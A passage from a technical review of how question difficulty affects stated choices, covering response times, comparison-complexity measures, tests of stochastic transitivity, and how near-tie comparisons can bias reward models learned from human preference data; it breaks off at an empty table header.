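| Entropy from 0 to 1, UK and Germany | 0.215 | +24% |
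| Entropy from 0 to 1, Italy | 0.111 | +12% |
| One more unit of utility between the two sausages | −0.011 | −1% |
| Buying nothing | −0.425 | −35% |
| One question later in the survey | −0.086 | −8% |

Near-ties therefore take longer, but only by a few seconds. Atzori and colleagues write at one point that a question with an entropy of 0.4 takes about six seconds longer than one with an entropy of 0.9, but their estimates imply that the question with an entropy of 0.9 takes about two seconds longer. Practice, boredom or both had a much larger effect. If the 8% reduction applied at every step, people would answer the last question in less than half the time they spent on the first.

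Estimating the weights from the same ten answers may hide part of the entropy effect. Respondents who click quickly and at random tend to get small estimated weights, and so high entropy. Their short response times then pull the entropy coefficient down.

The result for buying nothing bears on whether people choose that option to avoid a hard question. Atzori and colleagues cite Dhar, who expected people to take longer when they chose nothing, and Johnson and Orme, who expected them to be quicker. Respondents in the Atzori study were quicker, which suggests that many saw at once that neither sausage was acceptable. But some may have been quick because they did not want to compare the sausages at all.

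### Careful or confused

A renter who takes 30 seconds to choose may be weighing rent against commuting time, rereading a confusing layout or answering the phone. One respondent took 177 minutes to answer a question about sausages. Atzori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a respondent concentrated for longer or was doing something else. They also note that two people can take the same time but put in different amounts of effort if one has a more efficient strategy.

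The difficulty scores help a little here. Duquette predicted each score from the average time the person spent on the other questions. People with longer average times gave higher scores. Within each person's own answers, however, a longer average went with a lower score, and Duquette suggests that longer times then reflect less time pressure. A simpler explanation is that the average leaves out the question being scored, so it is lowest for the slowest question. If someone takes 10 seconds on each of four questions and 30 on the fifth, the average for the other questions is 15 seconds when she scores a quick one and 10 when she scores the slow one. The negative relationship therefore means that people gave higher scores to the questions that took them longest.

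Taking longer over a hard question does not necessarily produce a better answer. In an experiment by Fischer and co-authors (2000), described by Duquette, people rated twenty options and later rated them again in a different order. When an option was good on some attributes and bad on others, people took longer to rate it and their two ratings differed more. However, Atzori and colleagues report that Börger (2016) found a higher scale, meaning lower error variance, when people took longer.

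Slower respondents can be more consistent than faster ones even if each respondent is less consistent on the questions that take longer. For example, one renter might spend 10 seconds on easy questions and 15 on hard ones, while another spends 20 and 30. The second may be more consistent on both kinds of question, though both renters are less consistent on the hard ones. A model that makes the scale depend on response time without separating differences between people from differences between questions will estimate a mixture of the two relationships.

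Time to think can also change more than the noise. Atzori and colleagues report that, in studies by Cook and co-authors, people given a night to think stated a willingness to pay that was 40% lower on average. A change of scale alone can't lower willingness to pay. The extra night may have changed the weights, perhaps because people remembered their budgets. But these studies varied the time available, not the difficulty of the question.

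### Effort and shortcuts

Longer looking and response times support one part of Swait and Adamowicz's account, that people put more effort into harder questions. They do not show whether that effort is enough to keep the scale from falling, and neither the Aberdeen regressions nor the sausage study estimated how the scale changes with entropy. Longer times also need not mean that people decided to try harder. Someone who reads until one flat is clearly better, as in Shugan's model, will read for longer when the flats are similarly attractive.

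People who switch to a simple rule, such as taking the cheapest flat, should answer faster. The observed slowing therefore counts against most people taking shortcuts on hard questions, but a minority still might. If 80% of people take 40% longer on a hard question, while 20% switch to the simple rule and take half as long, the average time still rises by 22%.

Eye movements are a more direct sign of the rule people use to choose. Someone who adds up each option's merits would probably read down one column at a time, while someone who chooses by the most important attribute would probably read across a row. Ryan and colleagues used an index that is positive for reading by option, negative for reading by attribute, and zero for random jumps between cells. The index was negative in 89% of cases. People moved between the two programmes' values of the same attribute in 16.5% of transitions, compared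 with the 7% expected from random jumps among 14 cells.

Their text reports that eye movements became more structured in harder questions, but the regression shows no such effect (coefficient 0.020, standard error 0.165). The outcome was also based on the absolute value of the index, so the model could not detect a switch from reading by option to an equally strong pattern of reading by attribute.

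Ryan and colleagues also tested whether reading direction predicted the use of random regret, a decision rule under which people try to avoid options that another option beats on some attribute. Allowing the rule to vary with reading direction improved the log likelihood only from −346.1 to −343.7 for four extra parameters, which is not significant (p = 0.3). Hermens, Krucien and Ryan (2024), in *The use of machine learning to understand the role of visual attention*, analysed 30 women's decisions on whether to accept chlamydia screening in 21 scenarios. Eye movements did not improve predictions beyond those made from the information on the screen. Both samples are small, and neither analysis tested whether the decision rule changed with difficulty.

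With 58 people, 12 questions and 14 cells, the Aberdeen data could have included 9,744 looking times, but the main regression has 8,421. The missing ones are probably cells that people skipped, because zero has no logarithm. If so, the regression only describes how long people looked at the cells they read. Comparing how many cells people skipped in easy and hard questions would test for simplification more directly, although people can also read a cell and then give it no weight.

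## Small value gaps and hard comparisons told apart (1969–2026)

Two flats can be hard to choose between because they are almost equally good, or because one is cheap and the other is close to work. Either can make people slower and less sure, so response times and certainty ratings alone cannot distinguish the two causes. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have looked for evidence of the difference in people's choices.

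### Three flats and three tests

Consider flats A (€900, 50 m², 40 minutes), D (€900, 60 m², 40 minutes) and B (€1,060, 60 m², 20 minutes). With the weights used so far, their utilities are −1.5, −0.5 and −0.3. Suppose 98% of people choose D over A, because it offers more space for the same rent, and 53% choose B over D, because the two are almost equally good. B's utility exceeds A's by more than D's does, so if only utilities matter, at least 98% should choose B over A. But suppose only 62% do, because B costs €160 more than A and the choice therefore involves a trade-off that the choice between D and A does not.

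*Is Complexity the Problem* (Si, 2026) describes three classes of model that differ in whether they allow this. In the table, u is utility, F is an increasing function that turns a comparison into a probability, and c is how difficult a pair is to compare. The tests apply when people choose x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time.

| Class | Probability of choosing x over y | Test on the share choosing x over z | Required share for B over A |
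|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scalability | Depends only on u(x) and u(y) | At least the larger of the other two shares | At least 98% |
| Moderate utility | F([u(x) − u(y)] / c(x,y)), where c is a distance | Above the smaller of the other two, unless all three are equal | More than 53% |
| Weak utility | The same, but c need not be a distance | At least 50% | At least 50% |

The 62% share fails strong stochastic transitivity, the test for simple scalability, but passes the other two tests. The ordinary logit is simply scalable. The entropy model for two options is too, if it uses its own weights and the better option's share rises with its lead. A logit whose scale depends on how many attributes differ is a weak utility model, with c equal to 1/μ.

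Moderate utility requires c to behave like a distance, so the difficulty of comparing B and A is at most the difficulty of comparing B and D plus that of comparing D and A. The test follows from this. The lead of x over z is the sum of the leads of x over y and of y over z, and c(x,z) is at most c(x,y) + c(y,z). Dividing the summed leads by the summed difficulties gives a number between the ratio of lead to difficulty for x and y and the ratio for y and z. The ratio for x and z is therefore at least the smaller of those two ratios, and the probability of choosing x over z is at least the smaller of the two corresponding probabilities.

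Si credits simple scalability to Krantz (1964), weak utility to Luce and Suppes (1965) and moderate utility to Halff (1976). Moderate transitivity characterises the moderate utility class, as He and Natenzon proved. Tversky and Russo (1969) had already argued that similar options are easier to compare. They also took a more direct approach, asking questions with a known best answer and counting how often people got them wrong.

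### Lotteries with a right answer

Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, used the direct approach on a large scale. They gave 1,148 people a selection from 2,220 lottery problems, most of them with two lotteries, and asked which lottery would pay more on average if a computer ran it 100,000 times. A correct answer could earn $10, and no lottery was paid out, so people's attitudes to risk did not matter. The average error rate per problem was 27%, and the middle half of the problems fell between 14% and 38%.

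Enke and Shubatt then turned the error rates into an index. They used a statistical selection method (LASSO) to pick, from 46 features of the problems, those that best predicted errors, and then replaced these with a handful that are easier to interpret. They estimated each feature's effect on the error rate using three quarters of the problems and tested the predictions on the rest. The index for any other lottery problem is the error rate predicted from its features.

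| Feature of the problem | Change in the predicted error rate |
|---|---|
| Excess dissimilarity (logarithm) | +5.2 points per unit |
| Neither lottery dominates the other | +6.8 points |
| Size of the payouts (logarithm) | +3.6 points per unit |
| Number of possible payouts (logarithm) | +4.5 points per unit |
| Both lotteries can lose money | +2.9 points |
| Both have compound probabilities | +15 points |
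| Difference in average payout | About −3 points for the first dollar, then less |

Excess dissimilarity was the best predictor of errors. It is the average absolute gap in payout when the two lotteries are lined up from their worst outcomes to their best, minus the difference in their average payouts. It is zero if one lottery is at least as good at every point. Excess dissimilarity alone accounted for more than three times as much of the predictable variation in errors as the difference in average payout did.

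Two problems that Enke and Shubatt picked as illustrations show how the measure works. Here people chose the option they preferred.

| Lottery | Sure payment | Average payout of the lottery compared with the sure payment | Excess dissimilarity | Index | Share choosing the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 (99%) or $33 (1%) | $25 | −$6.85 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 9% |
| $8 (75%) or $52 (25%) | $26 | −$7.00 | 13.0 | 0.24 | 42% |

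The two problems have almost the same difference in average payout, but nearly five times as many people chose the lottery in the second. The rise in excess dissimilarity accounts for almost all of the difference in the index. However, some of the 42% may have liked the chance of winning $52, and the share doesn't show how many did so and how many misjudged the lottery.

### From the index to ordinary choices

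Repeated answers to the same problem are more informative, because a steady taste for risk does not make someone change her answer. Enke and Shubatt applied the index to 10,923 problems with nearly a million ordinary choices. Most came from a 2021 data set by Peterson and colleagues, in which people answered each problem five times in a row. The share of people who changed their answer at least once rose with the index (correlation 0.56) and was 35 percentage points higher at an index of 0.5 or more than at zero.

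| Outcome | Variation explained by the index | By the difference in average payout | By the difference in estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who changed their answer | 30% | 2% | 3% |
| Choices against an estimated preference model | 36% | 11% | 20% |
| Self-reported uncertainty (500 problems) | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The last column uses prospect theory, a model in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. The comparison is somewhat unfair to value differences, because each regression fits a straight line, whereas errors fall quickly and then level off as the value difference grows. The comparison also uses one set of estimated preferences for everyone, so it cannot measure how close any one person was to indifference. Excess dissimilarity avoids this problem because it needs no estimated preferences.

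The index mixes closeness in value with difficulty, since both raise the error rate. To separate them, Enke and Shubatt also computed a scale for each problem by dividing the log odds of a correct answer by the difference in average payout. If 73% answer correctly when the lotteries differ by $5, the log odds are 1 and the scale is 0.2 per dollar. If 73% are also correct when the difference is $10, the scale is 0.1, so that comparison is harder even though the values are further apart. They predicted the inverse of this scale from the problem's features, excluding the difference in average payout, and used the prediction in a logit model of ordinary choices.

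This is a heteroscedastic logit in which the complexity measure comes from a separate task with known answers. A model in which people maximise average payout explained 46% of the variation in choice shares with a constant scale and 60% when the scale depended on complexity. Prospect theory explained 58% with a constant scale and 69% with a varying one. Adding one parameter for complexity improved the simplest model slightly more than adding all the features of prospect theory did.

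Difficulty also seemed to make choices noisier rather than make people dislike complicated options. In problems with a known correct answer, where people chose between a lottery and a sure payment, the lottery's complexity was uncorrelated with how often they chose it. People chose complex lotteries less often when the lottery was the right answer (correlation −0.42) and more often when it was the wrong answer (0.46).

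This kind of noise can look like a preference. When Enke and Shubatt fitted a standard model of risk attitudes to problems in which the lottery paid more on average than the sure amount, the estimates implied that people disliked risk. In problems where it paid less, the estimates implied a slight liking for risk. Most laboratory studies use the first kind of problem, so they may overstate how much people dislike risk.

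All of this assumes that whatever makes an average payout hard to work out also makes a lottery hard to evaluate by one's own tastes. The evidence for this is reasonably good. Across problems, people's uncertainty in the task with known answers had a correlation of 0.62 with their uncertainty in ordinary choices. But the assumption is easier to accept for lotteries than for flats, because both lottery tasks combine payouts with probabilities.

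### Dividing the lead by the differences

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, built a measure that also applies to products with several attributes. With β(k) as the weight of attribute k, the ease of comparing x and y depends on

r = |V(x) − V(y)| / [|β(1)(x(1) − y(1))| + … + |β(K)(x(K) − y(K))|]

The numerator is the lead in utility, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences on each attribute, also in units of utility. The ratio is 1 if the better option is at least as good on every attribute, and it approaches 0 as the advantages and drawbacks cancel out. The denominator is a distance, so this is a moderate utility model. Shubatt and Yang relate the ratio to choices by

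probability of choosing the better option = (1 − κ) − (0.5 − κ)(1 − r)^γ

where κ is the error rate when there is no trade-off and γ sets the shape of the curve. The table uses κ = 0.02, which is invented, and γ = 0.5, a value they use in simulations. The one-difference and trade-off pairs are the ones from the discussion of attribute measures.

| Pair | Lead in utility | Sum of absolute differences | Ratio | Predicted share of the better option | Logit share at μ = 1 |
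|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-difference pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 73% |
| Trade-off pair | 1 | 9 | 1/9 | 53% | 73% |
| A and D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 73% |
| A and B at €1,100 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 59% | 73% |
| A and C | 1 | 7 | 1/7 | 54% | 73% |
| A and B at €700 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 98% | 95% |

At a constant scale, entropy is 0.58 for each of the first five pairs. The ratio also produces the shares in the example with three flats. It is 1 for D and A, which gives 98%; 1/9 for B and D, which gives 53%; and 3/7 for B and A, which gives 62%.

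The ratio does not change if every difference doubles. A flat that is €1 cheaper and otherwise identical has a ratio of 1, and so does one that is €200 cheaper. This agrees with Bliemer and colleagues' finding that people answered a question without a trade-off far more consistently than its entropy implied. If the researchers' assumed weights were linear, the ratio is 1 for that question and about 0.28 for the one that set travel time against price, so the ratio ranks the two correctly.

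In Shubatt and Yang's measure, the same weights determine both an attribute's value and its contribution to difficulty. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that some attributes may be harder to trade off than their weights suggest, and they generalise the measure in an appendix. Attention is another possible source of difficulty. Ghaderi's attention-entropy model uses the entropy of attention across attributes, not the entropy of choice probabilities across options. Whatever flats are on offer, the entropy is 1.10 if a renter divides her attention equally among rent, size and commute, and 0.64 if she gives rent 80% and the others 10% each. If attention multiplies the weights, such a shift also changes how much rent she would pay for a shorter commute, which a change of scale cannot do.

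### Phone plans and delayed payments

Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio on phone plans with two to four attributes, such as a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and their possible bonus depended on how much money they saved. In one of the paper's examples, plan x costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan x′ costs $32 plus $1.60, and plan y costs $10.95 plus $4.45. For a customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes, x and x′ each cost about $50, which is about $11 less than y. But x is almost as good as y on the monthly fee and much better on the data price, so its ratio is 0.99. The ratio for x′ is 0.21, because its saving of about $32 on data is partly offset by $21 more in fees.

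Each person answered 50 questions, ten of which were repeats. People changed their answer to a repeated question about 5% of the time when the ratio was close to 1, and more than four times as often when it was lowest. Wrong answers, response times and self-reported uncertainty also rose as the ratio fell. All of these results held after controlling for the difference in value, so closeness in value cannot explain them.

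Similar ratios for lotteries and for payments at different dates gave similar results. The share of changed answers for lotteries rose from 16% to almost 30% as the ratio fell. Enke and Shubatt had already analysed most of the lottery data, so the phone plans and delayed payments are the more independent evidence. The model accounted for 70% of the predictable variation in choices between phone plans and over 90% for lotteries and delayed payments.

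In this model, hard comparisons between two options add noise but still leave people more likely to choose the better one. With more options, difficulty can favour a particular option. Suppose flats A and B are hard to compare, and a researcher adds a third flat that is identical to A but costs €50 more. People can see at once that A beats the new flat, which makes A look better relative to B. The entropy scale can only pull the odds between A and B towards even, whereas this model allows a majority to choose A even if B is better.

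Valuations can go wrong in the same way. Most people prefer a 94% chance of $4.75 to a 19% chance of $23.50, but they put a higher price on the second lottery. Shubatt and Yang argue that the second lottery is harder to compare with sums of money, so people price it too close to the middle of the range they are offered. When participants instead stated what chance of winning a fixed prize would be as good as each lottery, the contradiction disappeared on average. People with stable preferences who use no shortcuts can therefore still give systematically distorted answers.

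### KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks

Si objects that researchers who estimate comparison difficulty often pool answers from many people and treat them as one person's choices. In a 2018 experiment by Clithero, 31 people chose between all pairs of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's with a share of 0.84, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks with 0.58, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks with only 0.61. Simple scalability requires the last share to be at least 0.84. KitKat may be harder to compare with Fruit Snacks than with another chocolate, but the same shares can come from 31 people who never hesitate:

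| Ranking, best first | People |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 18 |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 7 |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 5 |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 1 |

Of the 31 people, 26 prefer KitKat to M&M's, 18 prefer M&M's to Fruit Snacks, and 19 prefer KitKat to Fruit Snacks, which matches all three shares exactly.

Si asks whether any mixture of people could have produced a set of shares if each of them satisfied simple scalability, and calls this collective rationalizability. The method first works out every set of choice probabilities that a single person of this kind could have. It then adds all the weighted averages of those sets, since the pooled shares of a mixed population are weighted averages. With three options, the result is a simple condition:

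1 ≤ P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

Someone with a fixed ranking agrees with one or two of these three statements, so the average number of agreements must lie between 1 and 2. The snack shares add to 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81. For weak utility with differing tastes, the limits are 0.5 and 2.5. Si also developed a statistical test of whether a violation could be due to chance, based on the distance between the observed shares and the nearest permitted ones.

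The second data set, by Prashnani and colleagues (2018), has 192,000 judgements of which of two distorted images looked more like an original. The published data do not identify which answers came from the same person. Si checked every group of three, four or five options in both data sets. The table gives the percentage of groups that violate each model, and the last two rows give the corresponding percentages for random numbers.

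| Data | Options in the group | Simple scalability, one taste | Moderate utility, one taste | Weak utility, one taste | Simple scalability, differing tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 3 | 41.8 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Snacks | 5 | 99.0 | 57.7 | 26.4 | 0 |
| Images | 3 | 29.8 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Images | 5 | 92.6 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| Random numbers | 3 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Random numbers | 5 | over 99.9 | 99.5 | 88.3 | 95.2 |

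Differing tastes alone explain every violation in the snack data and nearly all of them in the image data, where the statistical test rejected this explanation for only 66 of 174,720 groups of five. Random data fail the differing-tastes model more often than they fail weak utility, so its good fit does not come merely from allowing almost anything. They fail moderate utility more often still. Scored by the gap between failure rates on random numbers and on real data, moderate utility does better than differing tastes for groups of three and worse for groups of five.

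The failure rates for a single taste also do not account for chance. With 31 people, a share near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.09. In one group, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 votes to 13. This cycle violates even weak utility, but three such narrow majorities could easily arise by chance. Si notes that there is still no valid statistical test for the models with one taste.

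A separate task gave direct evidence that the snack eaters' preferences differed. For each snack, they said ten times whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers bar. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and never M&M's, and six did the opposite. Only five of the 31 ever changed their answer about either snack.

### What differing tastes leave open

Si's result undermines inferring hard comparisons from inconsistent choice shares in pooled data. Taste heterogeneity can look like difficulty because it adds unexplained variance for every attribute on which the options differ. In pooled data, the value gap is therefore divided by something like a distance between the options, as in moderate utility, even if nobody finds any comparison hard. This weakens part of Shubatt and Yang's evidence, because the choice shares they fit for lotteries and delayed payments pool many people.

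But the snack and image data do not show that all comparisons were equally hard. Si proves that with five or fewer options and differing tastes, simple scalability and moderate utility permit the same shares. Data from people who find some comparisons much harder than others, in the way Shubatt and Yang describe, would therefore always pass the test. For example, the three flats' shares of 98%, 53% and 62% came from a formula in which everyone has the same tastes and only difficulty varies, but they pass because the sum in Si's condition is 0.53 + 0.98 + 0.38 = 1.89, which is within the limits.

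If the share choosing A over B were 0.9, B over C 0.9 and A over C 0.6, differing tastes could not be the only explanation. The shares choosing A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, and differing tastes alone allow at most 2. These shares would also rule out moderate utility, with or without differing tastes, and therefore Shubatt and Yang's ratio. A test on three options can therefore support comparison difficulty only in a form that violates the triangle inequality.

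Si's objection does not apply to the phone plans or to the lottery task with known answers, because everyone there had the same goal, such as finding the cheaper plan, so differing tastes cannot explain wrong answers. For ordinary lottery choices, Shubatt and Yang also measured errors against each person's own estimated preferences, and the ratio predicted them about as well. Some people's changed answers to repeated lottery problems are further evidence, although some of these people may have been close to indifferent by their own tastes. For flats, snacks or public policies, where no one knows the right answer in advance, the same evidence would require repeated answers from the same people, which neither the snack pairs nor the published image data include.

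## Near-tie comparisons and inferred rewards (2018–2026)

Developers of robots and of language models (programs that generate text) also infer what people value from their choices. They show someone two robot movements or two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a model that assigns each output a number, called its reward. Training then makes outputs with a high reward more likely. The reward corresponds to the systematic utility V of a flat.

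Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is the two-option logit with the reward r in place of V and a scale of 1 for every question. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call it the foundation of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on comparisons. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but keep the formula. Raheja and Pochhi list two ways real answers violate the model, preferences that run in cycles and differences between annotators (the people who compare the outputs), but they do not list a scale that varies with the difficulty of the question.

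A scale that is wrong by the same factor everywhere does little damage. In the usual set-up, training gives each output a probability proportional to

p0 × exp(r / b)

where p0 is its probability before this training and b is a constant that limits how far training can change the system. If the annotators' scale is really 0.5, every estimated reward is half as large as it should be, and the developer can restore the same probabilities by halving b. If the scale drops only in some comparisons, the rewards are wrong relative to each other and no value of b corrects them.

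### Questions with unpredictable answers

Comparisons take annotators' time, so researchers look for rules that pick the most useful question to ask next. Many of these rules choose a question whose answer the current reward model cannot predict, meaning one with high entropy. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that such a question can be too hard for people to answer. In its example, a robot has to learn how fast someone wants it to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. A correct answer to "4.9 or 5.1?" would rule out half of the possible speeds, but hardly anyone could tell the two movements apart.

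Bıyık and colleagues examined a popular rule called volume removal, which picks the question that should eliminate the most candidate weights. For each option, the rule averages the predicted choice probability over all the candidates. The question's score is 1 minus the sum of the squares of these averages, so it is highest when the averages are equal. Identical options have equal averages, so the rule gives its top score to a question that cannot reveal anything. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice only because search algorithms tend to stop at other questions.

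They proposed maximising information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. The table uses two attributes and two equally likely candidate pairs of weights, (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Difference between the options | Log odds under each candidate | Volume removal score | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy | Information gain |
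|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| (3, −3) | 3 and −3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The average entropy is the mean of Swait and Adamowicz's index, computed with each candidate's weights. Information gain therefore favours questions that the researcher cannot predict but the respondent can answer easily. Bıyık and colleagues report that users found these questions easier, in simulated tasks and with a real robot, and that the rewards improved faster. Their method can also subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes, and stop when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty.

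The questions are easy only if the scale is the same for all of them, as Bıyık and colleagues assume. The options in the last row differ widely in opposite directions, which makes a comparison hard in Shugan's account. If the scale fell to 0.5 for that question, its information gain would be 0.22 instead of 0.50. At a scale of 0.25, the gain would be 0.07, and the question with smaller differences would be better to ask.

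### One easy pair and one close pair

Suppose annotators judge answers by accuracy and clarity, with true weights of 2 and 1. In the easy pair, one answer is a point more accurate and equally clear, so the attribute difference is (1, 0) and the utility difference is 2. In the close pair, one answer is a point more accurate but a point less clear, so the attribute difference is (1, −1) and the utility difference is 1. At a scale of 1, 88% of annotators choose the better answer in the easy pair and 73% in the close pair.

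A developer who fits the Bradley-Terry model to these two pairs has two log odds and two unknown weights. The log odds of the easy pair give the weight on accuracy. Subtracting the log odds of the close pair from that weight gives the weight on clarity.

| How people answer | Log odds, easy pair | Log odds, close pair | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of 1 for both pairs | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) |
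| Scale of 0.5 for both pairs | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |
| Scale of 0.5 for the close pair only | 2 | 0.5 | (2, 1.5) |
| Close pair judged by accuracy alone | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) |

Halving the scale everywhere leaves the ratio of the weights at 2. Halving it only for the close pair makes clarity look too important, because the model attributes the more even split to the drawback in clarity. A system trained on these weights would give up a point of accuracy for 1.33 points of clarity, whereas the annotators would want at least 2. If people judge the close pair by accuracy alone, the system would instead learn that clarity is worthless.

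At an exact tie, with a difference of (1, −2), extra noise doesn't bias the estimated weight on clarity, which is still 1 because choices split evenly at any scale. More generally, if the close pair differs by (1, −c) and only its scale is halved, the estimate is 1/c + 0.5. This is 1.5 when c is 1 and 1.03 when c is 1.9, so the error disappears as the options approach a tie. A change of decision rule biases the estimate as much at a tie as anywhere else. If 88% choose the more accurate answer at the tie, the estimated weight on clarity is 0. Slovic's participants mostly settled ties by the more important attribute, so researchers can't assume that answers to ties are random.

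Two pairs are not enough to detect any of this, because two weights always fit two log odds exactly. Adding a third pair that differs only in clarity, by (0, 1), makes detection possible. Its true share is 73%, but the weights (2, 1.5) predict 82% and the weights (2, 0) predict 50%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of the close pair and the third pair must add up to those of the easy pair. They do when the weights and scale are constant (1 + 1 = 2). The sum is too low (1.5) if the close pair is noisier and too high (3) under the accuracy-only rule, so the direction of the discrepancy indicates which error has occurred.

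To have an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy at the 5% level, this test needs about 590 answers per pair for the extra noise and about 190 for the change of rule. It also assumes that people answer the two pairs without a trade-off at a scale of 1, but Bliemer and colleagues found that almost everyone answered such a question correctly. If 98% chose the better answer in both the easy pair and the third pair, the sum would be too high even if nobody had changed their rule.

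### What a single reward converges to

With more pairs than weights, the Bradley-Terry model usually cannot match every share. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with enough data, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones. Closeness here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and each pair counts in proportion to how often people compare it.

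The result therefore depends on which questions the developer asks. The table gives the estimated weights when people answer all three pairs in the example.

| How people answer the close pair | Equal numbers of answers | Ten times as many answers to the close pair |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of 0.5 | (1.76, 1.14) | (1.70, 1.19) |
| Accuracy alone | (2.46, 0.80) | (2.68, 0.73) |

The true ratio is 2, but when people judge the close pair by accuracy alone, the estimated ratio is 3.1 with equal numbers of answers and 3.7 when most of the data come from the close pair. Repeatedly selecting the least predictable question can therefore increase the bias while making the estimates look more precise.

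Pukdee and colleagues checked their result in a simulation with 16 items and between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. When the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points as the number of comparisons grew. When the choices violated the model, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. The estimated rewards approached the same target in both cases, because the researchers had designed the violation to leave that target unchanged. Violations that come from difficulty need not do so, and in the table above they move the target.

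The paper also states that the model is appropriate when the preferred and rejected answers to a given request are independent of each other. Creating the better answer by editing the worse one breaks this condition and produces a nearly identical pair.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, starts from annotators with limited attention. In Xing's model, the log odds of an answer are

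log odds = η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward that a careful annotator would see, β is the scale for that question, and η covers influences unrelated to quality, such as the order of the two answers. Economic theory motivates the formula. If attending to information is costly, β is low for questions where the relevant evidence is costly to find.

A question can then be hard because Δ is small, which Xing calls "hard because close", or because β is small, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". For example, two medical answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that takes an hour to check. Annotators can split evenly on both pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the answers nearly equal rewards in either case. Annotators' choices on one pair identify only the product of β and Δ, even when η is zero. This resembles the distinction between small value gaps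 and comparison difficulty, but here the difficulty lies in finding the facts as well as in trading off attributes.

When the scale β is small, it takes many answers to identify the better of two outputs. Xing proves that a developer who accepts at most a 5% chance of error needs at least 13 answers if the log odds are 0.5 and at least 324 if they are 0.1. Halving β roughly quadruples the minimum.

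Xing's main example has three outputs with true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log odds that annotators prefer the better output are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, so the majority chooses correctly on every pair, with shares of 60%, 60% and 88%. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B above A because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does.

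The scales in this example are 0.4, 0.2 and 2, a tenfold range, which is wider than the yogurt and orange juice studies found across most of their questions. A much smaller range can reverse a near-tie. If B has a reward of 1, C has 0 and A leads B by a small amount d, the inferred ranking puts B above A once the scale for B against C is more than 1 + 3d times the scale for the other two pairs, as long as the log odds are small. With d = 0.1, a scale just over 30% higher is enough. Picking B over A then loses little reward in any one case, but the system learns the wrong preference about whatever separates the two.

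### Scales that vary

Some reward models let the scale vary, but not always with difficulty. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) estimated one scale for each type of feedback. Seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals in a small grid world. Demonstrations were hard to give because the controls were slippery, and estimating their scale improved the inferred rewards. People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so estimating that scale mattered less. The study shows that the scale can depend on the kind of task, but it can't tell us whether close pairs are noisier than easy ones because it used one scale for all comparisons.

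Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make the scale a function of the annotator's characteristics, such as age or gender. They take the idea from the scale models of Fiebig and colleagues. The scale can be negative, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse answer. Because the scale multiplies the reward, they fix part of the scale function in advance to tell the two apart. They also compute confidence intervals, which let a developer check whether two answers with similar rewards really differ.

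A complexity measure could in principle enter the same function. But Liu and colleagues simplify one of their conditions by assuming that the annotator's characteristics are independent of the answers shown, and a measure computed from those answers would violate that assumption.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, make the scale depend on the question. In their model, each person has an ideal point, and an item's value falls with the square of its distance from that point. They describe three existing assumptions about the scale and add their own.

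Suppose a renter's ideal flat has 60 m², and we measure distance in units of 10 m². If two flats have squared distances a and b from the ideal, the better flat's lead is |a − b|. If d is the distance between the two flats, the scale is 1 under constant noise, 1/(2d) under distance-normalised noise and exp(−2d) under distance-decaying noise. In the fourth model, which Nadagouda and colleagues call confidence-aware, the error in judging a flat grows with its squared distance from the ideal, so the scale is 1/√(a² + b²). The table sets all other noise constants to 1.

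| Flats on offer | Lead | Constant | Distance-normalised | Distance-decaying | Confidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
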